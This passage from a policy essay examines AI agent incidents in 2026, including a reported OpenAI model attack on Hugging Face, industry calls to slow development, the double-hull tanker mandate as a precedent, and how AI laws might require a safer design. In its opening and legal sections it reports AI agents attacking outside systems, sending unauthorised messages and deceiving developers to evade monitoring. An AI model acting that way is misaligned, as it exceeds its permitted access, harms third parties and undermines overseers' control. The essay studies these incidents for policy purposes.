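Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar mixture of causes: poor operational security, reasoning by the models that favoured the conclusion they needed, and the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also says many of the behaviours have changed considerably as Anthropic's training has improved, as quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Yet the case that worries Anthropic least involved Claude Opus 4.6, which tried eight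 times to abandon its task before it attacked anything. The three that worry it more involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model about as capable as Mythos 5. Four cases are too few to show a trend, but they do not suggest that newer training has solved the problem.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the causes of serious incidents. These researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether a behaviour disappears. For example, if leaving out the teamwork exercises stopped the unauthorised messages, developers could redesign those exercises and keep the method. If similar behaviour kept returning in stronger models after each repair, Bengio's explanation would seem much more plausible.

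The July investigation could not determine what role training played, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and the training runs had begun in May and June. The best evidence on this question therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is good evidence that training contributed to the incident, but it can't show whether the fault lies in particular rewards or in rewarding agents for results at all.

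### What people asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories include chief executives and chief scientists, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

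The statement's signatories ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The quoted passage concerns the speed of development and would apply equally to any design. Besides the break-in, the signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of rapid and unsettling progress.

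In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws also urged companies to agree on a common pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. No company wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would get ahead, and a company that switched to an unproven design on its own would have the same problem. A general slowdown could give an alternative design time to catch up, provided the limits did not slow that design too.

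Hugging Face, the victim, did not ask for a different design either. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The company's business depends on people sharing and using today's models, so it had little reason to want them replaced.

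### Where the money went

The best evidence of new demand is the Canadian and German funding for Scientist AI. In its September announcement, LawZero cited "recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries" as a reason the world needed alternatives. But The Logic reported that Canada's AI minister had said in February that the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", and LawZero was already planning to grow to more than 200 staff. Canada's joint declaration with Germany also dates from February. The July incident therefore cannot have started the funding, though it may have increased the amount or brought the decision forward.

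Even this money will first support the dominant design, because Scientist AI will initially be used as a guardrail for other AIs.

There is less evidence about how customers responded. In August, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* linked to a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. A company with that revenue does not look to be in commercial trouble, but some customers may still have left, and much of the revenue may have come from contracts signed before July.

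Researchers may be harder to attract to safer AI projects than funding. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October, Bengio (2026) urged the staff of those companies to quit and said that what LawZero and similar groups lacked was time and people. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described former colleagues as resigned to the race. Bengio also recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown in speeches to the UN Security Council much like his own. People who agree with Bengio about the danger can still prefer to work on the existing systems, where they have far more computing power and information.

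None of this shows whether insurers or corporate buyers have changed their terms. Their contracts would be a better test than public statements because contracts put a price on the risk. A higher premium for all AI agents would mostly encourage companies to use fewer agents or supervise them better. Insurance would favour another design only if insurers charged less for it, and they would need evidence that it was safer.

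Lawsuits could have a similar effect. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that AI companies could face prosecution if a victim files a criminal complaint. Marcus thinks the ignored warnings would be powerful evidence against OpenAI in court. But a company found liable for ignoring warnings can protect itself by acting on later ones, without changing how it trains its models.

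### What an incident would need to change the design

People would first have to agree that the cause lay in the design. This is more plausible because several companies use the same training method and had similar incidents. But in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, the models were taking hacking tests with their usual safeguards reduced or removed, so people could blame the test conditions instead. That would be much harder after a serious incident involving an ordinary product with its safeguards working.

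It also matters whether there is an identifiable victim and what that victim wants. Hugging Face could name its losses and negotiate directly with OpenAI, but it shared OpenAI's interest in the existing technology. A hospital whose patients were harmed would be more likely to sue or demand a ban. Such victims might not be the developer's customers, so courts and governments would have to make the developer bear the cost of the harm.

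Finally, customers would need an alternative to buy. In July the only alternatives on sale were other companies' agents, which were built by the same basic method. Agents based on Scientist AI are probably years away.

The delay matters because pressure fades. In the earlier example, a developer would switch only if the incumbent's expected penalty exceeded the alternative's by more than 35. Suppose an incident raises that gap to 40, and the gap then halves every year as attention moves elsewhere. It falls to 35 after about ten weeks, and the developer would not switch to an alternative that arrived later. An incident twice as serious, with a gap of 80, would leave about 14 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a very serious incident may do little for a design that is several years from completion.

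Repeated incidents could keep developers under pressure to switch designs. If one incident a year added 40 to the gap, and the gap still halved each year, it would be 20 just before the second incident, 30 before the third and 35 before the fourth. After the fourth it would stay above 35, and developers would be willing to switch whenever an alternative arrived. This assumes the repairs fail. If OpenAI's new rewards and monitors make each incident less serious than the last, the gap may never get that large.

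## The law that replaced single-hull oil tankers

An oil spill in Alaska in 1989 led to a law requiring a different tanker design. Neither the reactor accidents nor the Hugging Face incident has led to a comparable law. In 1990 about 4% of the world's oil tankers had double hulls. By the start of 2011, double-hull ships made up about 94% of tanker capacity. The United States began the change by setting dates after which single-hull tankers could not enter its waters, and its share of the oil trade was large enough to influence what shipyards built for everyone else. But Congress named one design instead of stating how safe a tanker had to be, which shut out a rival design that international regulators accepted as equivalent.

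### From one spill to a deadline

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001) ranks the spill 26th by size among tanker spills since 1975. The largest, from the Atlantic Empress in the Caribbean in 1979, was 84 million gallons, but the Exxon Valdez spill did far more to change American policy.

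Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Tankers ordered from 30 June of that year needed a double hull to carry oil in American waters. Older ships could keep carrying oil there for a time that depended on their age and size. Under the final limits in the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, a single-hull ship of 5,000 to 30,000 gross tons had to stop at 25 years old and a larger one at 23. Ships with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, got five more years. Regardless of age, single-hull ships had to stop after 1 January 2010, and those with a double bottom or double sides after 1 January 2015. One exemption let single-hull tankers unload until 2015 at an offshore deepwater port or into smaller ships at sea.

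### What the second hull does

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double-hull tanker has two, with an oil-free space of up to two metres between them. If a rock or another ship opens only the outer layer, the oil stays in. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors the oil trade in Prince William Sound, notes that this has happened in a number of accidents. The second hull does not prevent accidents, and a violent enough impact pierces both layers.

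Regressions on accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008 estimate that a double hull reduces the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and by 20% in tank-barge accidents. Double hulls explain only part of the long decline in spills, however. The volume of oil spilled from vessels in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, and the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) rules out double hulls as the cause because the first compulsory retirements of single-hull vessels came only in 1995. It credits better inspections and owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, which the Act had increased. The Act's liability rules therefore probably changed behaviour years before its design rule did.

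ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* reports that tankers spilled about 4,000 tonnes of oil worldwide that year, excluding acts of war, roughly a ninth of what the Exxon Valdez lost. But the number of spills has stopped falling. It has averaged seven a year so far this decade, slightly more than in the 2010s, although single hulls had almost disappeared by then.

The National Research Council estimated that a double-hull tanker cost 9% to 17% more to build than a single-hull one and 5% to 13% more to operate and maintain. Replacing the world's 3,000 or so single-hull tankers with double-hull ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than doing the same with new single-hull ships, or about 10 cents for each barrel of oil carried. Shipping a barrel cost about a dollar, which was 5% to 10% of the delivered price, so the change would make oil at most 1% more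 expensive.

Ships that carry oil between American ports changed more slowly. American law requires owners to build them in the United States, where construction costs much more, and owners were unsure of future demand. Double-hulled ships made up 15% of that fleet's capacity in mid-2000, compared with 39% of the world fleet's capacity a few months later.

### How an American rule became a world standard

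The United States failed to persuade an international conference to require double bottoms in 1973, and in 1990 it acted alone. It then accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil, and foreign-owned or foreign-registered ships carried more than 99% of its seaborne crude imports, as the National Research Council points out. Regulating only American shipowners would have achieved little, so Congress applied the Act to every tanker in American waters, whatever its flag. In the switching rule, P_I rose by the value of American trade for all owners at once.

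The Transportation Research Board explains that the American rule set the standard for the world because most tankers might trade with the United States at some point. Even an owner with no such plans had a reason to order a double hull, since a future customer or second-hand buyer might want to sail there.

In November 1990 the United States also proposed an international rule to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO adopted one in March 1992, for tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more ordered after 6 July 1993. Marine Link's *Worldwide Tanker Order Book Hits 15-Year High* reported in 1992 that double hulls accounted for 28% of tanker orders. This was far above their share of the existing fleet, which suggests that American law was already having an effect, but most tankers on order still had other designs. Under the international rule,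 owners could no longer order new single-hull tankers of that size for use outside American waters.

IMO also applied the requirement to existing ships, but gradually. Shipyards could not have converted every single-hull tanker at once without immense disruption to world trade, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*. Two European spills then shortened the timetable. After the Erika accident off France in December 1999, IMO adopted a faster phase-out. In November 2002 the Prestige sank off Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board, and the Spanish government responded with its own restrictions on entry, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual (2003). France also acted alone, and the European Commission adopted a new timetable. Europe was using access to its ports much as the United States had, and IMO again followed. In December 2003 it brought the final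 date for most remaining single-hull tankers forward from 2015 to 2010, as Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) reported.

In January 2011, single-hull ships still made up 26 million of the world's 475 million deadweight tons of oil tankers, according to UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport 2011* (2011). Most operated in developing countries, for example between Indonesian ports or carrying Saudi oil to India and Egypt, under exceptions that IMO allowed until 2015.

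| Date | Share of the world tanker fleet with double hulls | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4% | National Research Council |
| 1994 | 10% | National Research Council |
| Early 2001 | 39% of capacity, 37% of ships | Transportation Research Board |
| January 2011 | About 94% of capacity | UNCTAD |

### The tanker that American law left out

The main rival to the double hull was the mid-deck tanker. It has double sides but a single bottom, and a horizontal deck divides its cargo tanks into upper and lower halves. It relies on water pressure instead of a second layer of steel. If something makes a hole in the bottom, the oil stays in as long as

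ρ_oil × h < ρ_sea × d

where h is the height of the oil above the hole, d is the depth of the hole below the sea's surface, and the two values of ρ are the densities of oil and seawater. Suppose a ship's bottom is 20 metres below the surface, and its oil weighs 0.86 tonnes per cubic metre against seawater's 1.025. In an ordinary tank with 28 metres of oil, the oil presses down with 24.1 tonnes per square metre and the sea pushes back with 20.5. Oil pours out until about 23.8 metres are left, a loss of 15%. With a deck at 14 metres, the oil below it presses down with only 12 tonnes per square metre, so seawater flows in and holds the oil up against the deck.

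A mid-deck tanker should therefore lose little oil even from a gash deep enough to open both layers of a double hull. But any hole in its bottom opens a cargo tank, so it might leak some oil in a minor grounding where a double hull would leak none.

IMO accepted the mid-deck as an alternative to the double hull in 1992, and a Swedish variation on it in 1997. The United States objected that an alternative should be proven first, and Maritime Reporter (1992) noted that no mid-deck tanker was in operation or under construction. To prove the design at sea, an owner would have had to pay for a ship that could not carry oil to the United States. By 2001 nobody had built a mid-deck tanker. The American law that ended the single hull's lead had also helped lock in the double hull.

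The Coast Guard had little freedom to change this. When ten commenters asked it to permit alternatives, it answered in *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) that the Act "accepts only the double hull design" and that Congress would have to amend it. The Transportation Research Board later wrote that American law did allow officials to approve equivalent designs. The text of the law supports the Coast Guard's reading, at least for large ships. It lets vessels under 5,000 gross tons use a system that is as effective as a double hull, but for larger vessels it only orders officials to study alternatives and report to Congress. In 2004 Congress asked for an index to compare designs, and the Coast Guard announced one in the Federal Register's *Environmental Equivalency Evaluation Index* (2005). The requirement for large ships still names only the double hull.

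### Naming a design or naming a result

The Oil Pollution Act is a design mandate, a rule that specifies how a product must be built. A performance standard would have set a required result, such as a maximum expected spill, and left the method to the tanker's designer. Supporters of performance standards argued that mandating one design would discourage people from inventing a better one.

The mandate also allowed poorly designed double hulls. To save money or steel, a designer could leave out the lengthwise walls that divide cargo tanks, so each tank ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that such ships would spill about twice as much on average as double-hull tankers with those walls, and that in the worst accidents they would do worse than older single-hull ships. Four of the 19 double-hull designs it analysed could also become unstable while loading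 or unloading, though all four met every design rule in force in 1997. All four had these wide tanks, as did more than half of the double-hull tankers under 160,000 deadweight tons then in service.

A test of how much oil a ship would spill could have revealed this, but regulators would first have had to agree on what to measure. The Transportation Research Board estimated that a spill of 50 million gallons does only about eight times as much environmental harm as one of 500,000. If one design spills 50 million gallons in one accident out of 100 and nothing in the others, while a second spills 500,000 gallons in 20 out of 100, the first spills five times as much oil in total but, by that estimate, does less than half the harm. The Coast Guard cared most about how often a ship would spill nothing, because it read the Clean Water Act as prohibiting any spill. IMO combined the chance of no spill,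 the average spill and the extreme spill, with weights chosen so that the double hull and the mid-deck would score equally. A performance standard can therefore also include a decision about designs, which fewer people will notice there.

Testing also takes a lot of work. To test its own method, the Transportation Research Board simulated 80,000 collisions and groundings and, separately, 11,200 oil spills in different places and weather. It needed complete ship plans, and it still described the available tools as not fully validated. Checking for a second hull is much easier. The IMO compromised by specifying the double hull and letting anyone with a different design try to show that it was equally good. That seems the better model for a new technology, because most builders can follow the simple rule while regulators can still approve a better design.

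### Whether the same method could work for AI

Double hulls changed tankers much less than Scientist AI would change AI systems. Owners could keep the same engines, crews, ports and customers. Double hulls did replace single hulls, but the change was closer in size to adding a guardrail to a model than to changing how developers train it.

It also helped that shipyards already knew how to build double hulls, so Congress could require them for ships ordered that same summer. No one has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI, so a law requiring it today would effectively ban the most advanced AI until someone did.

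An inspector can measure the gap between a ship's hulls, but it is harder to tell how a developer trained an AI model by examining the numbers that make it up.

The cost of double hulls was also roughly known, at about 10 cents a barrel, and easy to pass on. For AI, cost estimates vary widely even for monitors and guardrails, and nobody has a reliable figure for a complete replacement.

A similar law for AI could take effect faster, because AI models are replaced much sooner than tankers. The phase-out of single hulls took 25 years partly because tankers last that long. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) reports that the last ones were at the end of their working lives when the American deadline arrived. A law that applied only to new AI models could still change most of those in use within a few years.

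Finally, the American oil market was too large for most shipowners to leave. AI companies are also reluctant to leave large markets, but a company could sell a compliant model there and keep selling the old design elsewhere, much as the last single-hull tankers ended up in Indonesia. Those tankers were too far away to spill oil on American coasts, but an AI agent running in one country can attack computers in another. Closing its market to dangerous AI would therefore protect a country less than closing its ports protected the United States, so the country would have a greater need for an international rule.

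## Whether AI laws could require a verifiable design

No AI law in force in December 2026 specifies how developers must train a model, and neither do any of the main bills in the US Congress. Most existing rules govern process, requiring companies to assess risks, publish a safety plan and report incidents. Some newer bills govern results, by letting officials block a model that seems too dangerous. The double-hull law governed design, and an AI law of that kind would have to define the safer design precisely and give inspectors a way to check whether a company had used it.

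### Rules already in force

The EU AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. As adopted, it allowed the European Commission to fine them from August 2026. Makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission plans to focus enforcement on whether companies that signed the code follow it. A company can meet all these duties with an ordinary agent if it tests and monitors that agent well.

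California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also process rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both, along with a newer Illinois law, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each company still sets its own safety standards, as Robert Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The two older laws come closest to addressing design in their definition of a safety incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A developer may therefore have to report behaviour that Bengio blames on the training method, but it does not have to change the method.

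The federal government formally asks for less. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework through which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that also relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

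### Two models withdrawn in June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as the loss of public access. Both descriptions can be right, because a company that sells to anyone online would struggle to block all foreigners without cutting off its other customers too.

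Just Security had argued that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to license models without authority from Congress. Export controls avoided that problem because they rest on an existing law. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It also reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

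A government can therefore take a leading model off the market within days, even without a new AI law. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, not how a company builds it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval method "opaque" and "almost vibes-based". A developer that doesn't know why officials might block a model cannot expect a different design to protect it. In the switching rule, the expected penalty rises for both the incumbent and the alternative, so the difference between their penalties stays about the same. OpenAI responded by restricting its customers, which was much quicker than changing how it trained the model.

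### What Congress and California are considering

The three strongest federal proposals would replace this improvised system with a new Commerce Department regulator that could order evaluations and block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Government-licensed private organisations would assess companies' safety practices, and the version introduced in July let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two lead sponsors, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. That definition sets a minimum level of harm,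 but no probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies, setting safety standards and letting the commerce secretary block a release. The regulator could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a minimum of human oversight during development. These powers would affect how companies build models, but a company could obey every limit and still train agents by reward.

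A smaller bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require an actual feature. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. This requirement is easier to write than a rule about training because officials can order a drill to test the shutdown. But the bill's definitions leave a gap, since they cover incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to other people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

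| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | In force | Process |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Enacted | Process |
| June executive order | Signed; voluntary | Process: early government access |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Process, with an emergency power |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Results: approval before release |
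| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Results, plus limits on development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Design of one feature |
| California's new plan | Recommendations | Process and results |

California may act first. Under the plan Wiblin describes, independent evaluators would have full access to each large company, which would have to prove that it met minimum standards. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing more models until it did. The state could also limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. The plan does not specify a design, but it would create inspectors with access to the training process, which a rule requiring a verifiable design would need.

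Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". The ban would apply to every design, so a Scientist AI predictor that reached this level would be illegal even if it had no goals. For people who consider any AI that powerful too dangerous, this is an advantage. But the ban would give developers little reason to choose a safer design, because it would prohibit every design at or above that level and treat all designs alike below it.

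The president, who has said the claim that AI will take over is a "hoax", could veto any federal bill. Wiblin thinks Congress does not yet have the votes to override a veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, so the prospects could improve. The question of requiring a verifiable design will matter most if one of these bills passes, because the new regulator would then have to write the standards.

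### Making the dangerous combination expensive

Lawmakers could also favour safer designs without requiring any of them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He proposes strict liability for developers of such systems, so a victim would have to show that the system caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems would be treated more leniently.

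The Future of Life Institute (2026) has since published a model bill that applies strict liability to catastrophes caused by the most powerful systems. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller firms, which cannot test or fix the underlying model.

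The rule of proof could matter a lot in the earlier switching example, where a developer switches only if the penalty gap is more than 35. Suppose the incumbent would do 50 worth of harm to outsiders over the planning period, and the alternative 5. If victims have to prove negligence and succeed one time in five, the expected penalties are 10 and 1, and the gap of 9 is far too small. Under strict liability for both designs, the penalties are 50 and 5, so the gap is 45 and the developer switches. Keeping the negligence rule for the alternative raises the gap only to 49, so nearly all of the effect in this example comes from holding the incumbent strictly liable.

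But a company can't pay more than it owns. If 40 of the incumbent's expected penalty of 50 comes from disasters for which the company could pay only a quarter of the damage, that penalty falls to 20. The gap is then at most 19, and the developer keeps the incumbent. Liability is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Aguirre most. Compulsory insurance could help if an insurer could price the risk and pay such a claim.

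Under a rule based on Aguirre's three properties, a Scientist AI predictor would get easier treatment because it is not autonomous, even though it is general and would be highly capable. An ordinary agent with a Scientist AI guardrail would still have all three properties, so the rule would give its developer little credit for adding the guardrail, except through the accidents it prevents. The rule would also favour today's conventionally trained language models if they only answered questions. It discourages autonomy, but a customer can add that later by connecting a model to software tools. The law would then have to decide whether the original developer shares liability for the resulting agent.

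The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would mostly affect developers of agents, since a system that only returns probabilities takes few actions against anyone. Courts may start to answer some questions about liability before Congress does, because California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

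### Asking for a number

A regulator could also approve a system only if its developer supplied a quantitative safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the probability of a specified harm is below a set limit. This is a performance standard, but a strict enough limit would favour some designs over others.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 per task takes about 30,000 clean trials, which is practical. But if the limit were a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident as large as those in the FRONTIER Act, testing alone would take the equivalent of 300,000 years of operation without such an incident, under conditions like those of real use.

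To meet such a limit, a developer would need an argument based on how the system works. Guaranteed safe AI aims to provide one, and Scientist AI's safety bound is another attempt. The rule would also allow developers of ordinary agents to offer an argument, perhaps based on several independent safeguards.

Nobody can yet produce a convincing estimate of failure risk for any leading system, though, and a bad estimate may be worse than none. A developer could arrive at 1 in 100,000 by assuming that five safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, and multiplying the rates. If one agent could defeat all five by the same method, the true figure might be close to one in ten. Regulators would need to challenge the assumptions as well as check the arithmetic. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would instead require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety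 in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The company would not control those tests, but testing has the same statistical limit wherever it happens.

### Drafting a design rule

A law that went further and required a verifiable design would have to settle at least six things. The table below sets them out for two illustrative rules, one based on Scientist AI and one on guaranteed safe AI. No legislature is considering either rule.

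| What the law must settle | Ban on training by real-world outcomes | Required proof against a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The developer never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its outputs | The system meets a published safety specification |
| Evidence | Training code, data, and records of what the chips did | The proof, the world model, and a digital fingerprint of the program in use |
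| Who checks | Inspectors with access throughout training | A simple program checks the proof; experts judge the world model |
| Threshold | All models that cost more than $100 million to train | Probability of harm below 1 in 10,000 a year, in listed uses |
| Transition | New models first, then withdrawal of old ones | One use at a time, as specifications become ready |
| Reach abroad | Every model offered in the country, wherever its developer trained it | Every system used in the country |

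The $100 million figure comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, which also requires at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system. A fixed sum is simple to apply but soon becomes outdated. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million after three years, and a newcomer could build one without being covered by the law. A threshold based on ability would last longer, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it.

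The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that an approval requirement can be enforced only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. If five companies each submitted six models a year and each review took 60 days, about five reviews would be under way at any time. The institute suggests that, with about five leading developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill for reviews by the National Security Agency, similarly says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Yet the bill would let a company deploy its model if the agency missed the deadline, so a shortage of reviewers would allow models to be deployed before their reviews were finished.

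### Where an outcome ban would leak

Suppose the first rule read: "No developer may reward, rank or select a model according to the effects of its outputs outside the computers used for training." This would prohibit rewarding an agent for winning real customers but not for winning simulated ones, and a realistic enough simulation could teach the same habits. Some of the habits behind the July attack had already appeared during OpenAI's training.

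If the drafter deleted the last six words of the rule, the rule might also ban rewarding a model for a correct proof, depending on whether a checker's verdict counts as an effect. It would probably ban training on human ratings, because a rating is an effect of the answer on the person reading it. Lawmakers might want that, since Bengio objects to such training too, but it would remove one of the main methods companies now use to make models refuse dangerous requests.

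A company could also use rewards indirectly. It could train an agent by outcomes in another country, record a million of the agent's successes, and then train a new model at home to imitate the recordings. The new model would never receive a reward. Banning such recordings would be a poor solution, because Scientist AI is also supposed to learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. The imitating model learns to copy the successful agent, while Scientist AI learns to estimate what happened and why. The law would therefore have to regulate the training objective as well as the reward, in terms exact enough for a court to apply.

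Checking would be difficult even with good definitions, because inspectors would depend on training records. Suppose a model takes 100 days to train and the records account for 95 of them. The other five days could be breakdowns, or could include three days of hidden outcome training. Tamper-resistant logs on the chips would leave less time unaccounted for. California's proposed quarterly reports on how companies divide their computing would be a start, but Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research to avoid the cap. They could relabel outcome training too.

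The rule would probably still change what companies do. A large developer has thousands of employees who might report a secret training run, and lying to inspectors would be very risky. A company that followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose would be harder to stop than one that plainly broke the law.

### Where a required proof would leak

The second rule has the opposite strengths. Once a regulator has the proof, a small program can confirm it in public, and inspectors can use the fingerprint to check that the company is running the program it verified. A developer cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem, but can choose a theorem that is easy to prove.

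If companies wrote their own specifications, a company could prove only that its agent never sends more than a thousand emails an hour and call the agent safe. The regulator would therefore have to write them. A developer could still build overly favorable assumptions into the world model. The battery proof, for example, depended on how fast the grid recovers, and a company competing for approval would have a reason to assume a fast recovery.

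General-purpose assistants have no adequate specification yet, so a strict verification rule would ban them and a loose one would approve them based on a proof about something else. A law could avoid this by listing the particular uses it covers, but most AI would then fall outside it. A developer might also verify a small controller, then let an unverified model give it instructions within limits so wide that the proof offered little protection.

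One narrow version that looks practical soon is a law requiring proof that the software around an agent allows connections only to an approved list of computers. Engineers can state that property exactly, and it bears directly on the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, which all depended on an unintended internet connection. The proof would have to cover the settings in use. But such a law would regulate only the surrounding software, not the agent's training. The version easiest for a legislature to enforce would therefore make the incumbent design safer to keep.

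### Objections to a mandate

The most immediate objection is that no leading system could comply, so a short deadline would act as a ban, which lawmakers could impose more simply. Delaying the rule would allow time for an alternative to develop, but a date chosen in advance might be far too early or too late. Hashim already considers the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay for most measures very long given the current pace of AI. A California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028.

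Congress could instead tie the deadline to a demonstration. The requirement might take effect two years after a model built to the safer design matched a leading model from the previous year on published tests and an independent body confirmed that it met the safety condition. Developers would then know that the rule did not demand something impossible. But they would also have a reason to prevent the demonstration, for example by hiring away researchers working on the safer design. Public funding, such as LawZero now has, would make the demonstration less dependent on those developers.

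Foreign competitors are a harder problem. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, wrote after the June interventions that limiting releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. A rule covering every model offered in the country would treat foreign and domestic models alike, but it would not help American companies in other markets, and it could not easily stop people from downloading a foreign model and running it on their own machines. Gottheimer's separate bill on downloadable Chinese models covers only government devices and purchases. A state has even less reach than Congress, and Wiblin expects companies to argue that California's rules reach beyond its borders and violate free speech and due process.

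How much a country would lose by requiring the safer design depends on how far that design lagged behind the dominant one. If Bengio is right that it can match the incumbent at similar cost, the country would lose little. If it performed much worse on long tasks, countries that allowed ordinary agents would gain a real advantage until those agents caused a disaster, which might spread beyond their borders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues both that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers must slow down, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A country would know in advance how long that wait would last, but not how much it would lose by requiring a different design.

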